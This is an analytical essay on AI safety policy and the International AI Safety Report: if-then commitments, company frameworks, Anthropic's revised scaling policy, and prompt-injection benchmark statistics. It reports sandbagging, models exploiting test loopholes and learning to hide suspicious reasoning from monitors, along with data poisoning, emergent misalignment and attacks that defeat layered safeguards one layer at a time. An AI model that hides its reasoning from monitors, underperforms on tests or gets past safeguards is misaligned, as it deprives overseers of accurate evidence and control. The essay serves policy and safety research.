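Their immediate target was the debate over SB 1047, a California bill aimed partly at future risks from advanced AI. Several California members of Congress opposed it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties it was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

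Casper and colleagues replied that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive and threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other researchers could not learn from the case. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, for example, but models trained this way still show subtler biases.

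A third bias concerns harms with no precedent. An absence of accidents is weak evidence about rare disasters, yet the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches helped engineers disregard safety warnings before the 1986 disaster.

The best of these arguments may be that companies have a reason not to record the dangers of their products unless a law requires it. Lawyers commonly advise against writing such dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Years of waiting could therefore fail to produce the needed evidence.

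Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation by emphasising scientific doubt. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but it does not show that everyone who makes one is doing so. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas no comparable evidence exists for some of the disputed AI risks. Casper and colleagues themselves warned against treating everyone who favours "evidence-based" AI policy as a single camp.

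They also don't think that a government should always act early. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to require labels, because labels are meant to provide missing information.

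They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the UK only one, its AI institute.

Companies might object that so much documentation is a burden, or that it would lead to stricter rules later. The authors answered that leading developers had already promised to do some of the most demanding items on the list. They added that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers they were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This answer is convincing for a simple registration scheme, but less so for independent assessments of every advanced model, which need time, skilled people and access to the model.

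### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues aimed part of this criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, another writer of the Report, and 16 co-authors. The article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones too vague to act on, and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to industry.

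The two sides held similar views, though, on what governments should do next. Bommasani's group also wanted more testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although according to Casper and colleagues it did not say how regulators should bring these about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a fuller case for using policy to produce evidence. Because the science of AI is immature, the report treats evidence broadly, as careful analysis of both research and context, and recommends policies that generate better evidence for later decisions.

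To do this, governments can require developers to test models before release and publish the results, or set up a system for reporting accidents afterwards. They can also protect outside researchers, who often have to break a model's safeguards to test them. This may violate the company's terms of service and lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A legal "safe harbour" would protect researchers who act in good faith and report what they find.

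In the worked example, such policies reduce *q*. If *q* is 0.5, waiting has an expected loss of 7.25. If the government spends 0.5 on better monitoring and this reduces *q* to 0.2, its expected loss falls to 6.1, including the cost of the monitoring, and it doesn't have to decide whether the risk is real.

But evidence helps only if someone acts on it. The government in the example always adopts the measure as soon as the danger is clear, while a real one may hesitate because a rival country is developing the same technology, or may need two years to pass a law. Better information does little to solve either problem. Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to adopt measures to produce evidence about AI risks, but most were too new for anyone to judge their effects.

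### Resilience instead of forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who both contributed to the Report, would rather avoid the calculation. In a passage of their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quoted, they call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI "not meaningful", because there are no past data against which to check such predictions. If they are right, nobody can give a meaningful estimate of the probability that the worked example sets at 10%.

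They prefer policies that make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital that repairs its old software is safer from hackers, whether or not they use AI. Companies that sell materials for making viruses can screen their customers, which makes an attack harder with or without AI. Bengio and colleagues also included a section on resilience in the 2026 Report because they expected other safeguards to fail sometimes.

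Such measures are attractive even to someone who trusts the forecasts. Suppose the 5-unit measure in the example also brings 3 units of benefit unrelated to AI. Its net loss is then 2 units, and the point at which acting becomes better falls from 0.82 to 0.31.

Governments that invest in resilience still need forecasts. Their budgets are limited, so they have to judge which threats are growing to decide how much to spend on hospital software and how much on screening for viruses. Some harms may also be too large to recover from. Scientists who studied the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and Casper and colleagues quoted two historians of science who argued that the prediction led people to look for it. An approach that gave no weight to such predictions would have started later.

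### If-then commitments

The approach to this dilemma that the Report discusses most is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger which response. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model turns out to have a stated capability. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, then the developer will protect it better against theft, restrict what it does for users and monitor how they use it. Developers publish these promises in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which explain how they intend to manage severe risks as their models improve.

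This approach is attractive because nobody has to adopt a safeguard until there is a reason to. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. A company can also prepare its response in advance and so act faster.

But an if-then commitment is still a form of waiting. It works only if a test detects the capability in time, the safeguard is good enough, and the company is willing to apply it.

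Bengio and colleagues also mentioned a stricter approach, requiring a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. This differs most from a simple if-then commitment when the evidence is unclear. An if-then commitment lets a developer go ahead when its tests find nothing, while the stricter approach requires it to hold the model back until it can make a positive case for safety. In 2025 some developers moved partway towards this stricter approach by adding safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous capability.

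### What the frameworks contain

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. They compared frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Most of the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can act autonomously. They give less coverage to some other prominent harms, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. The frameworks also differ in how often the developer tests its models, how large a safety margin it leaves below each threshold and what it promises to do when a model crosses one. Meta said it would not release a model in its "high" risk category and would stop developing one in its "critical" category. Nvidia's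 framework requires approval from a business unit leader at its second-highest risk level and from an independent committee at the highest.

Few of the thresholds are numerical. One company's framework, as Bengio and colleagues quoted it, applies extra protection once a model can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using weapons of mass destruction. Competent testers could disagree about whether the same results show significant help. The company makes the final decision, and it loses money if it decides that the model has crossed the threshold.

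xAI and Magic tied their thresholds to benchmark scores, which leaves less room for interpretation. But a score measures what a model can do on a test, and the risk also depends on who can use the model, what else they would need and how well the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks, unlike safety rules in nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative limits on risk.

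Outside checks are also rare. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard external audits. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain, though they considered the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use.

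### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Three weeks after the 2026 Report came out, Anthropic changed one of the best-known if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had published the first version in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy research centre, the original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

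On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a more flexible policy. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME another reason, saying it made no sense for the company to make "unilateral commitments" if its competitors were "blazing ahead".

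Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

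That conclusion goes too far, since companies did apply extra safeguards in 2025 under their frameworks. Risk reports that outsiders review may also produce more useful evidence than a promise to pause. But the episode exposes a weakness that better tests would not fix. A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while its models are far from the threshold. Keeping the promise becomes harder when they get close, which is also when a voluntary promise is easiest to change. Bengio and colleagues had cited competition as one reason to expect the dilemma to persist even when the evidence is good.

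### From promises to laws

Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Legislators have taken up part of the idea. According to GovAI, company frameworks were a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as American states that have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

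These subjects are close to what Casper and colleagues meant by process regulation. California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but passed a law of this kind, SB 53, a year later. The state still has to work out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If a law relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, much will depend on what the companies promise in them.

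The federal government has kept to voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The audits would supply some of the outside checks that the frameworks lacked, if the auditors get enough access and can publish their findings.

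## The two updates of late 2025: faster capabilities, better but breakable safeguards

By the First Key Update in October 2025, many figures in the 2025 Report were out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best AI systems now solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from more than 100 fields, models released in early 2024 had scored under 5%, but the top score had reached about 26% by August 2025.

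### What reasoning models did to testing and oversight

Much of this improvement came from changes in post-training. Developers now rewarded models for solving problems correctly, as well as for giving answers that people liked, and let them use more computing power on each question. In July 2025, several models trained this way solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI agents also improved, with the leading ones succeeding half the time on software tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier.

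Reasoning models write out their steps, which gives people and other AI models a new way to check for signs of a harmful plan. But researchers found that these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The Second Key Update adds that if developers train a model on what a monitor finds in its steps, the model can learn to leave out the suspicious ones and still produce the harmful output, which the monitor may then miss.

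Test scores also became harder to interpret. One analysis found that models' output overlapped word for word with SWE-bench Verified problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks elsewhere, which suggests the models had memorised some of the SWE-bench problems. Another study found that reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks.

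All this suggests that the tests overstated what models could do. Sandbagging, which a few laboratory studies had found in models that recognised they were being tested, makes them understate it. Understating a model's abilities is the more dangerous error for safety decisions, and it is impossible to tell from a score alone which error it contains.

### Extra safeguards without proof of danger

Developers most needed clear results on biological weapons. The First Key Update cites a study in which language models did better than 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Troubleshooting advice could help a novice get past a failed experiment. But Bengio and colleagues called the evidence limited and contested, because other researchers had not replicated many of the studies and experts still disagreed about whether the models would give a realistic attacker much help.

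Three companies had to decide what to do about new models while this was unresolved:

- Anthropic could not establish that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its "ASL-3" protections, but it could not rule out that further testing would show this. It applied the protections anyway. They include stronger security against theft of the model and restrictions on uses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
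- OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 could help a novice create a biological weapon. It could not exclude this either, and released both with its "High capability" safeguards.
- Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think knew enough about such weapons to count as an early warning sign, and released it with additional mitigations.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further than a simple if-then commitment requires by adding safeguards when their tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. This is a sensible rule when one mistake is much worse than the other. Here, leaving a dangerous model unprotected could have led to deaths, while adding safeguards to a harmless one would have meant refusing some biologists' legitimate questions.

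Adding safeguards was also a fairly small sacrifice, because all three companies still released their products. Their decisions are good evidence that a developer will add filters when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, but not that it would hold back a profitable model for the same reason. Nor had anyone shown that the safeguards were strong enough. The First Key Update notes that users could get around many of the safeguards then in use.

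Anthropic has since become more definite about the danger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic therefore had its protections in use before it reached a firm finding. If it had waited for one, it would have had to build them in a hurry. The later finding does not prove that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous in 2025.

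### Progress and gaps in training

The Second Key Update covers safeguards, beginning with the removal of dangerous material from training data. Bengio and colleagues found this promising, with evidence that it works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This is probably because weapons work requires a lot of specialised knowledge, while a model can compose an insult from ordinary language.

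Filtering is less useful when the dangerous knowledge is also valuable. Coding skill, for example, helps both programmers and hackers. Companies want to sell models that code well, so they have to rely more on teaching them when to refuse.

In 2025, researchers improved how they train models to behave safely. They found ways to detect misleading patterns in human feedback and gave the people who rate answers better tools for spotting mistakes. They also developed adversarial training methods that work at a larger scale, and algorithms that make models harder to attack. Bengio and colleagues described these as real advances, but said that the methods worked better in some uses than in others and that attackers still routinely succeeded against new models.

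Some of the new findings were discouraging. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model produce undesired outputs in response to specific prompts. The number hardly depended on the model's size. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 is 0.000025% of the total, so a filter that catches 99.99% of bad material overall could still miss enough to matter.

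*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A developer who adapts a model for one narrow purpose may therefore need to retest it on everything else.

The Second Key Update cites the poisoning result as a sign that breaking safeguards is taking less effort relative to building them. The study shows that one kind of attack could take little effort, but it does not compare effort over time, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

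Safeguards had the largest gaps in open-weight models, whose capabilities were less than a year behind those of the leading closed models. Researchers could reverse machine unlearning in open-weight models with fewer than 100 training examples. Filtering the original training data seemed more robust, since there is nothing to recover if the model never learned the material. Bengio and colleagues still described the protection of open-weight models as immature.

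### Filters and monitors in layers

In 2025, some developers began requiring users to confirm an agent's plan before the agent acts. According to Bengio and colleagues, such monitoring and intervention can prevent many potential harms, and developers increasingly layer several safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports how much a second layer of protection adds. The company tested two models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to change what it does. It ran each test with and without a separate classifier that tries to detect such attacks.

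| Share of attacks that failed | Sonnet 4 alone | Sonnet 4 with classifier | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4.5 with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, chat and shared documents | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Operating a computer | 74.3% | 82.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Running commands and other tools | 90.6% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 99.4% |

For Sonnet 4.5, the classifier stopped about 85% of the attacks that got past the model in the third setting, but only about a fifth of those that got past it when it was operating a computer. In the computer-use setting, the newer model did better by itself than the older one, but the model and classifier together did no better than before. Apparently the classifier was already catching the attacks that the newer model now resists. The first two tests had only 70 to 110 cases each, so one percentage point is about one case.

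Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But an attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt may be able to defeat them one at a time, which would take about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all. In *STACK*, one of the Update's sources, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed that attacks designed to break each layer in turn could defeat a multi-layered system.

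Researchers made watermarks and other marks of origin more reliable in 2025, for instance by designing image marks that survive compression, but fairly simple editing could still remove or forge many of them. Proposals to give AI agents verifiable identities and keep logs of their actions were at too early a stage to judge.

Companies also revealed little about whether their safeguards worked. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development studied 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a scheme begun by the G7. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described led to better results. Bengio and colleagues cited the lack of shared ways to measure safeguards as a main reason their overall effectiveness "remains uncertain".

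### The prompt-injection series

The best-known number in the Second Key Update is about prompt injection, one of the few areas where researchers had compared many models on the same test. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the success rate of these attacks had fallen slightly over time, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. A chart shows results for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chart from the same source but gives the dates as May 2024 to August 2025. It describes the rate as falling but still "relatively high".

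The attacks came from a public competition in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, such as handling medical records or making purchases. Some attacks were hidden in outside material, which is what "prompt injection" usually means, and others were typed directly to the agent.

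The participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every situation. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7%. Larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so developers could not expect the problem to go away as models improved.

Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one try per situation, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of situations, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

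That is much higher than the Update's "about half". The Update's figures come from later tests, which Anthropic published in the Sonnet 4.5 document. Gray Swan ran the benchmark on 23 models, and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks. "About half" is therefore best read as describing the more resistant models near the end of the series, not a typical model from early 2025.

The rate is also a share of situations, not of attackers. A model scores 50% if at least one of ten attacks works in half of the situations. Because the benchmark consists of attacks that had already succeeded, it is a poor measure of how an average attacker would do. It may also understate the danger from a skilled attacker, who can adapt to the model. Zou (2025) warned in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security.

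### From ten tries to one

A 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries may correspond to a much lower success rate for each try. If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%.

The one-try and ten-try success rates matter for different kinds of attack. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people gets one try at each person's AI assistant, and at a 6.7% success rate would succeed against about 670 of them. Someone with a single target can keep trying, and after 100 independent tries at 6.7%, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%. To keep the ten-try rate down to 1%, a developer would have to cut the one-try rate to about 0.1%.

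Real tries are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model that came out after the Update's series ended:

| Number of tries | Expected if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because attacks succeed within a few tries in easy situations, while in hard ones they may fail however often the attacker tries again. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed in half of the situations and never in the rest, which would make the rate 50% for one try, ten or 100. So if situations differ in difficulty, a ten-try rate of 50% means an average one-try rate of at least 6.7% and possibly far more. A developer needs to publish results for several numbers of tries, because nobody can reliably calculate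 one result from another.

### The same measurements in late 2026

The best models have improved so much on this benchmark that "about half" no longer describes them. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic document from April 2026, the attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time with one try, and almost never even with 100.

Nobody can directly extend the Update's chart to the present, however, because Anthropic stopped using the benchmark when its models had nearly reached the best possible score. TechFeed reports that the replacement has 1,130 attacks in 28 situations, all hidden in outside material. Claude Opus 5 failed in 0.2% of cases when the attacker had one try and in 2.0% when the attacker had 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model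 on an external test of this kind.

Whether attacks succeed still depends heavily on what the system is doing. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. Opus 5 later did far better in a similar setting, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3%.

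Much less is known about other companies' models. When VentureBeat compared developers' documents in mid-2026, Anthropic had published results for four settings and for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, on already known attacks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of those delivered through outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If attempts were independent, an attacker using outside material would have about a 25% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. OpenAI used its own test, so the result is not comparable with Gray Swan's.

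People who invent new attacks also continue to succeed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second competition, in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. A newer test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers, including Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings.

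## Do the editions show safety methods catching up with capabilities?

Between the Interim Report of May 2024 and the 2026 Report, the assessment of safety methods improved for resistance to misuse, worsened for testing before release, and barely changed for training, interpretability and numerical assurance. Capabilities grew quickly throughout. The evidence in the editions is too uneven to show whether safety methods are catching up or falling behind, although at least one news outlet reported that the Report had found them to be falling behind.

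| Matter | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | Verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to be safe | No approach ensures harmlessness "in all circumstances" | No method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" | Developers "still cannot fully prevent" well-known harmful actions | Held | Evidence, a little |
| Resistance to misuse | Attackers get round safeguards "with low to moderate effort" | The same, in the same words | Attacks "have become more difficult" but sometimes work | Improved | Evidence |
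| Interpretability | "Severely limited" | "Severely limited", with some progress | Techniques "remain unreliable" | Held | Evidence, a little |
| Testing before release | Tests "often miss hazards" | The same, in the same words | Reliable testing "has become harder to conduct" | Worsened | Evidence |
| Numerical assurance | "Not yet clear how" to obtain guarantees | "No quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" | No "robust, quantifiable assurances" yet | Held | Mostly phrasing |

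Daniel Privitera was lead writer of both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, which may explain why whole phrases recur in them. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing in 2026, so new wording in that edition may reflect only the change of writers. A change in wording therefore matters only if new evidence supports it.

### Where the evidence changed

Resistance to misuse is the clearest improvement. Bengio and colleagues charted a falling success rate for prompt injection, but this is only indirect evidence that chatbots have become better at resisting users who want help with a crime.

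By 2026, testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Both are abilities, so in this case progress in capabilities directly reduced what developers could learn about safety. Bengio and colleagues also cited a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

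One part of risk assessment may have improved. The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that developers mostly tested finished models and often skipped the risk analysis that engineers in other fields do before they complete a design. The next year's edition names Meta and Anthropic as companies that map out in advance how people might misuse their models. This helps a developer decide what to test for, but it does not make the tests more reliable.

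The assessment of training methods did not change, although some of the evidence improved. In 2024 Bengio thought that improving human feedback was unlikely to be enough unless developers rethought how they train the most advanced models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial rethink, and according to Bengio and colleagues it can be ten times as effective as defences added later at stopping people from retraining an open-weight model to do harm. OpenAI used some techniques for resisting such tampering in the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions retrained for harm did not reach its "high" capability thresholds. These results are useful against harmful retraining but do little about harmful outputs in general.

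Interpretability researchers have begun to work on commercial models. In 2025 Anthropic started examining a model's internal computations to study its "intent" and whether it detected that it was being tested. But Bengio wrote in 2024 that interpretability methods were not competitive with other ways of assessing a model, and Bengio and colleagues wrote much the same in 2026. They added that developers had made little use of these methods in production systems.

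Numerical assurance changed least. Researchers have adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to advanced AI, and others are working on mathematical proofs that a model meets a safety condition. Bengio and colleagues noted that nobody can yet scale such proofs to large models, and that the proofs hold only if the model is used in the conditions its testers assumed. The "yet" in the 2026 verdict is therefore more a hope than a finding that numerical assurance will come.

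### What the texts say is falling behind

Each edition has a passage about something that cannot keep pace with AI. In May 2024, Bengio warned that regulation might already be out of date when it took effect. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies were deploying models "faster than their risks can be evaluated". The February 2026 edition describes legislation as too slow, because the best systems improve from month to month and a major law usually takes years.

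The 2025 passage comes closest to saying that safety methods are falling behind. But it compares risk assessment with deployment, which a company can delay. Bengio and colleagues blamed a lack of clear standards and rigorous evaluations, and said that outside auditors needed more resources, expertise and access. Companies could ease part of this problem now, without any advance in safety science, by giving auditors more time with each model.

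None of the three executive summaries states that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The 2026 chapter on risk management begins with the judgement that AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues then warn that it is hard to predict whether safeguards will protect against the risks of more capable systems. This is a weaker claim than a finding that safeguards have already fallen behind.

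Press coverage was less careful. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, called existing safety practices "insufficient" in its headline and said the 2026 Report had concluded that risks are growing because these practices "cannot keep up". The claim is clear, although the article is translated from German and the exact words may not be the journalist's.

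In 2024, Bengio used the word "insufficient" to make the narrower claim that existing methods could not *prove* that systems are safe. A method may be good enough in practice without such proof, just as a lock may be good enough for a house without proof that no burglar could pick it.

Later in its article, heise online correctly reported that safeguards are improving and that people can still get round them. It also wrote that the Report "calls for" stronger infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues listed these only as examples of how societies can become more resilient, because their mandate does not let them recommend policies.

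The journalist's conclusion that safety practices are not keeping up is still reasonable, because the 2026 Report says that capabilities are rising rapidly, that testing has become harder and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. But the conclusion is an inference from the Report, and the Report's chart of attack success is evidence against it.

### Longer tasks and fewer successful attacks

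The 2026 Report has figures with which a reader might try to check the claim. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time. The study behind the figure found that the length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months for six years. A year contains 12/7 of these periods, so the growth per year is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, enough to turn 9 minutes into 30. Over the 21 months between the Interim Report and the 2026 Report, the same trend gives three doublings, or an eightfold increase. (These are figures for 2025. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.)

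The nearest equivalent for safety is how often prompt injection succeeds within ten tries. That rate fell slightly, to about half, across models released between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025.

It makes no sense to subtract one of these trends from the other. Task length is an amount of time and can grow without limit, while a success rate is a share and cannot fall below zero. Even the speed of the improvement in safety depends on how one expresses it. Suppose the success rate had fallen from 60% to 50% in a year (the 60% is invented):

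- The success rate fell by a factor of 1.2.
- The share of situations in which the model held out, which went from 40% to 50%, grew by a factor of 1.25.
- The odds in the attacker's favour, which went from 3 to 2 down to even, fell by a factor of 1.5.

All three describe the same change, and there is no reason to compare any of them with 3.3. A later fall from 1% to 0.1% would be a tenfold improvement, but it would hardly show on a chart in percentage points.

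The growth rate of capabilities also depends on the measure. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the best systems scored under 2% in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025.

The task-length figure also depends heavily on how often the agent has to succeed. In 2025 it was about 2.5 hours for a 50% success rate, five times the figure for 80%. If both lengths double every seven months, an agent that now succeeds half the time on a given kind of task will need about 16 months of progress to succeed 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues thought that even 80% was probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions, and noted that the test tasks leave out many complications of real work, such as incomplete information. Safety depends on the rare failures that remain once a system is fairly reliable,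 and we can learn very little about those from the growth in task length.

### A target that moves

A more capable model also needs better safeguards. Bengio wrote in 2024 that a safety case is easier to make for a system with limited capabilities, because such a system often poses less risk. In 2019 the best language model could not reliably write a coherent paragraph, so it needed no protection against people who wanted help with a biological weapon.

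If the damage from a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of the tasks an agent can do, a developer would have to cut the attack success rate by a factor of 3.3 every year to keep the expected damage per attempt constant. A 50% rate would have to fall to about 15%, then 5%, then 1.4%. Halving the rate in the first year would be real progress, but the expected damage per attempt would still rise by about 65%.

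The assumption is a guess and probably wrong for many harms. An agent can delete a company's files in seconds, whether or not it can manage long tasks. With weapons, extra ability may add little danger until the model can supply a step that the attacker was missing. Safeguards could then be adequate for years and become inadequate when one new model comes out, even if they are as strong as before.

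It is also uncertain how far capabilities will advance. The 2026 Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from a halt in progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues called all four plausible. If capabilities levelled off, safety researchers could catch up without working any faster, though little that has happened in 2026 suggests this is happening.

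### Average gains and the worst case

A falling average can also hide an unchanged weakness. Suppose attackers know ten methods, each of which works half the time, and a developer blocks nine of them completely. The average success rate drops from 50% to 5%, but the tenth method still works half the time, and attackers soon learn to use it.

This is why the most important finding on the subject in the 2026 Report may be that progress on worst-case robustness is "slow" (Bengio et al.). The same section reports the falling success rate, and the two findings are compatible.

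Some methods can even move average and worst-case performance in opposite directions. Bengio reported in 2024 that adversarial training sometimes makes a language model less resistant to kinds of attack that were missing from the training. He also noted that even where it improves worst-case performance, developers may not use it if it makes the model worse on average. Customers notice average performance every day, so a company has a commercial reason to protect it first.

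### What a proper measure would need

The task-length study is a good model for a better measure of safety. Researchers collected 170 tasks, rated the difficulty of each by how long a professional would need, and fixed a success rate. This scale is the same for a model from 2019 as for one from 2025, so they could track progress across generations.

A measure of safety would need a similarly fixed standard of assurance. For example, testers might ask whether they can be 95% confident that a skilled attacker with 100 hours to spend will fail at least 99 times out of 100. The standard should fix the attacker's effort rather than the list of attacks, because developers can train their models against a fixed list. Testers would also have to keep the red team, its instructions and the model's tools constant, though Bengio and colleagues reported that some researchers doubt whether red-teaming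 results are reproducible. The model must also not behave differently because it has recognised the test.

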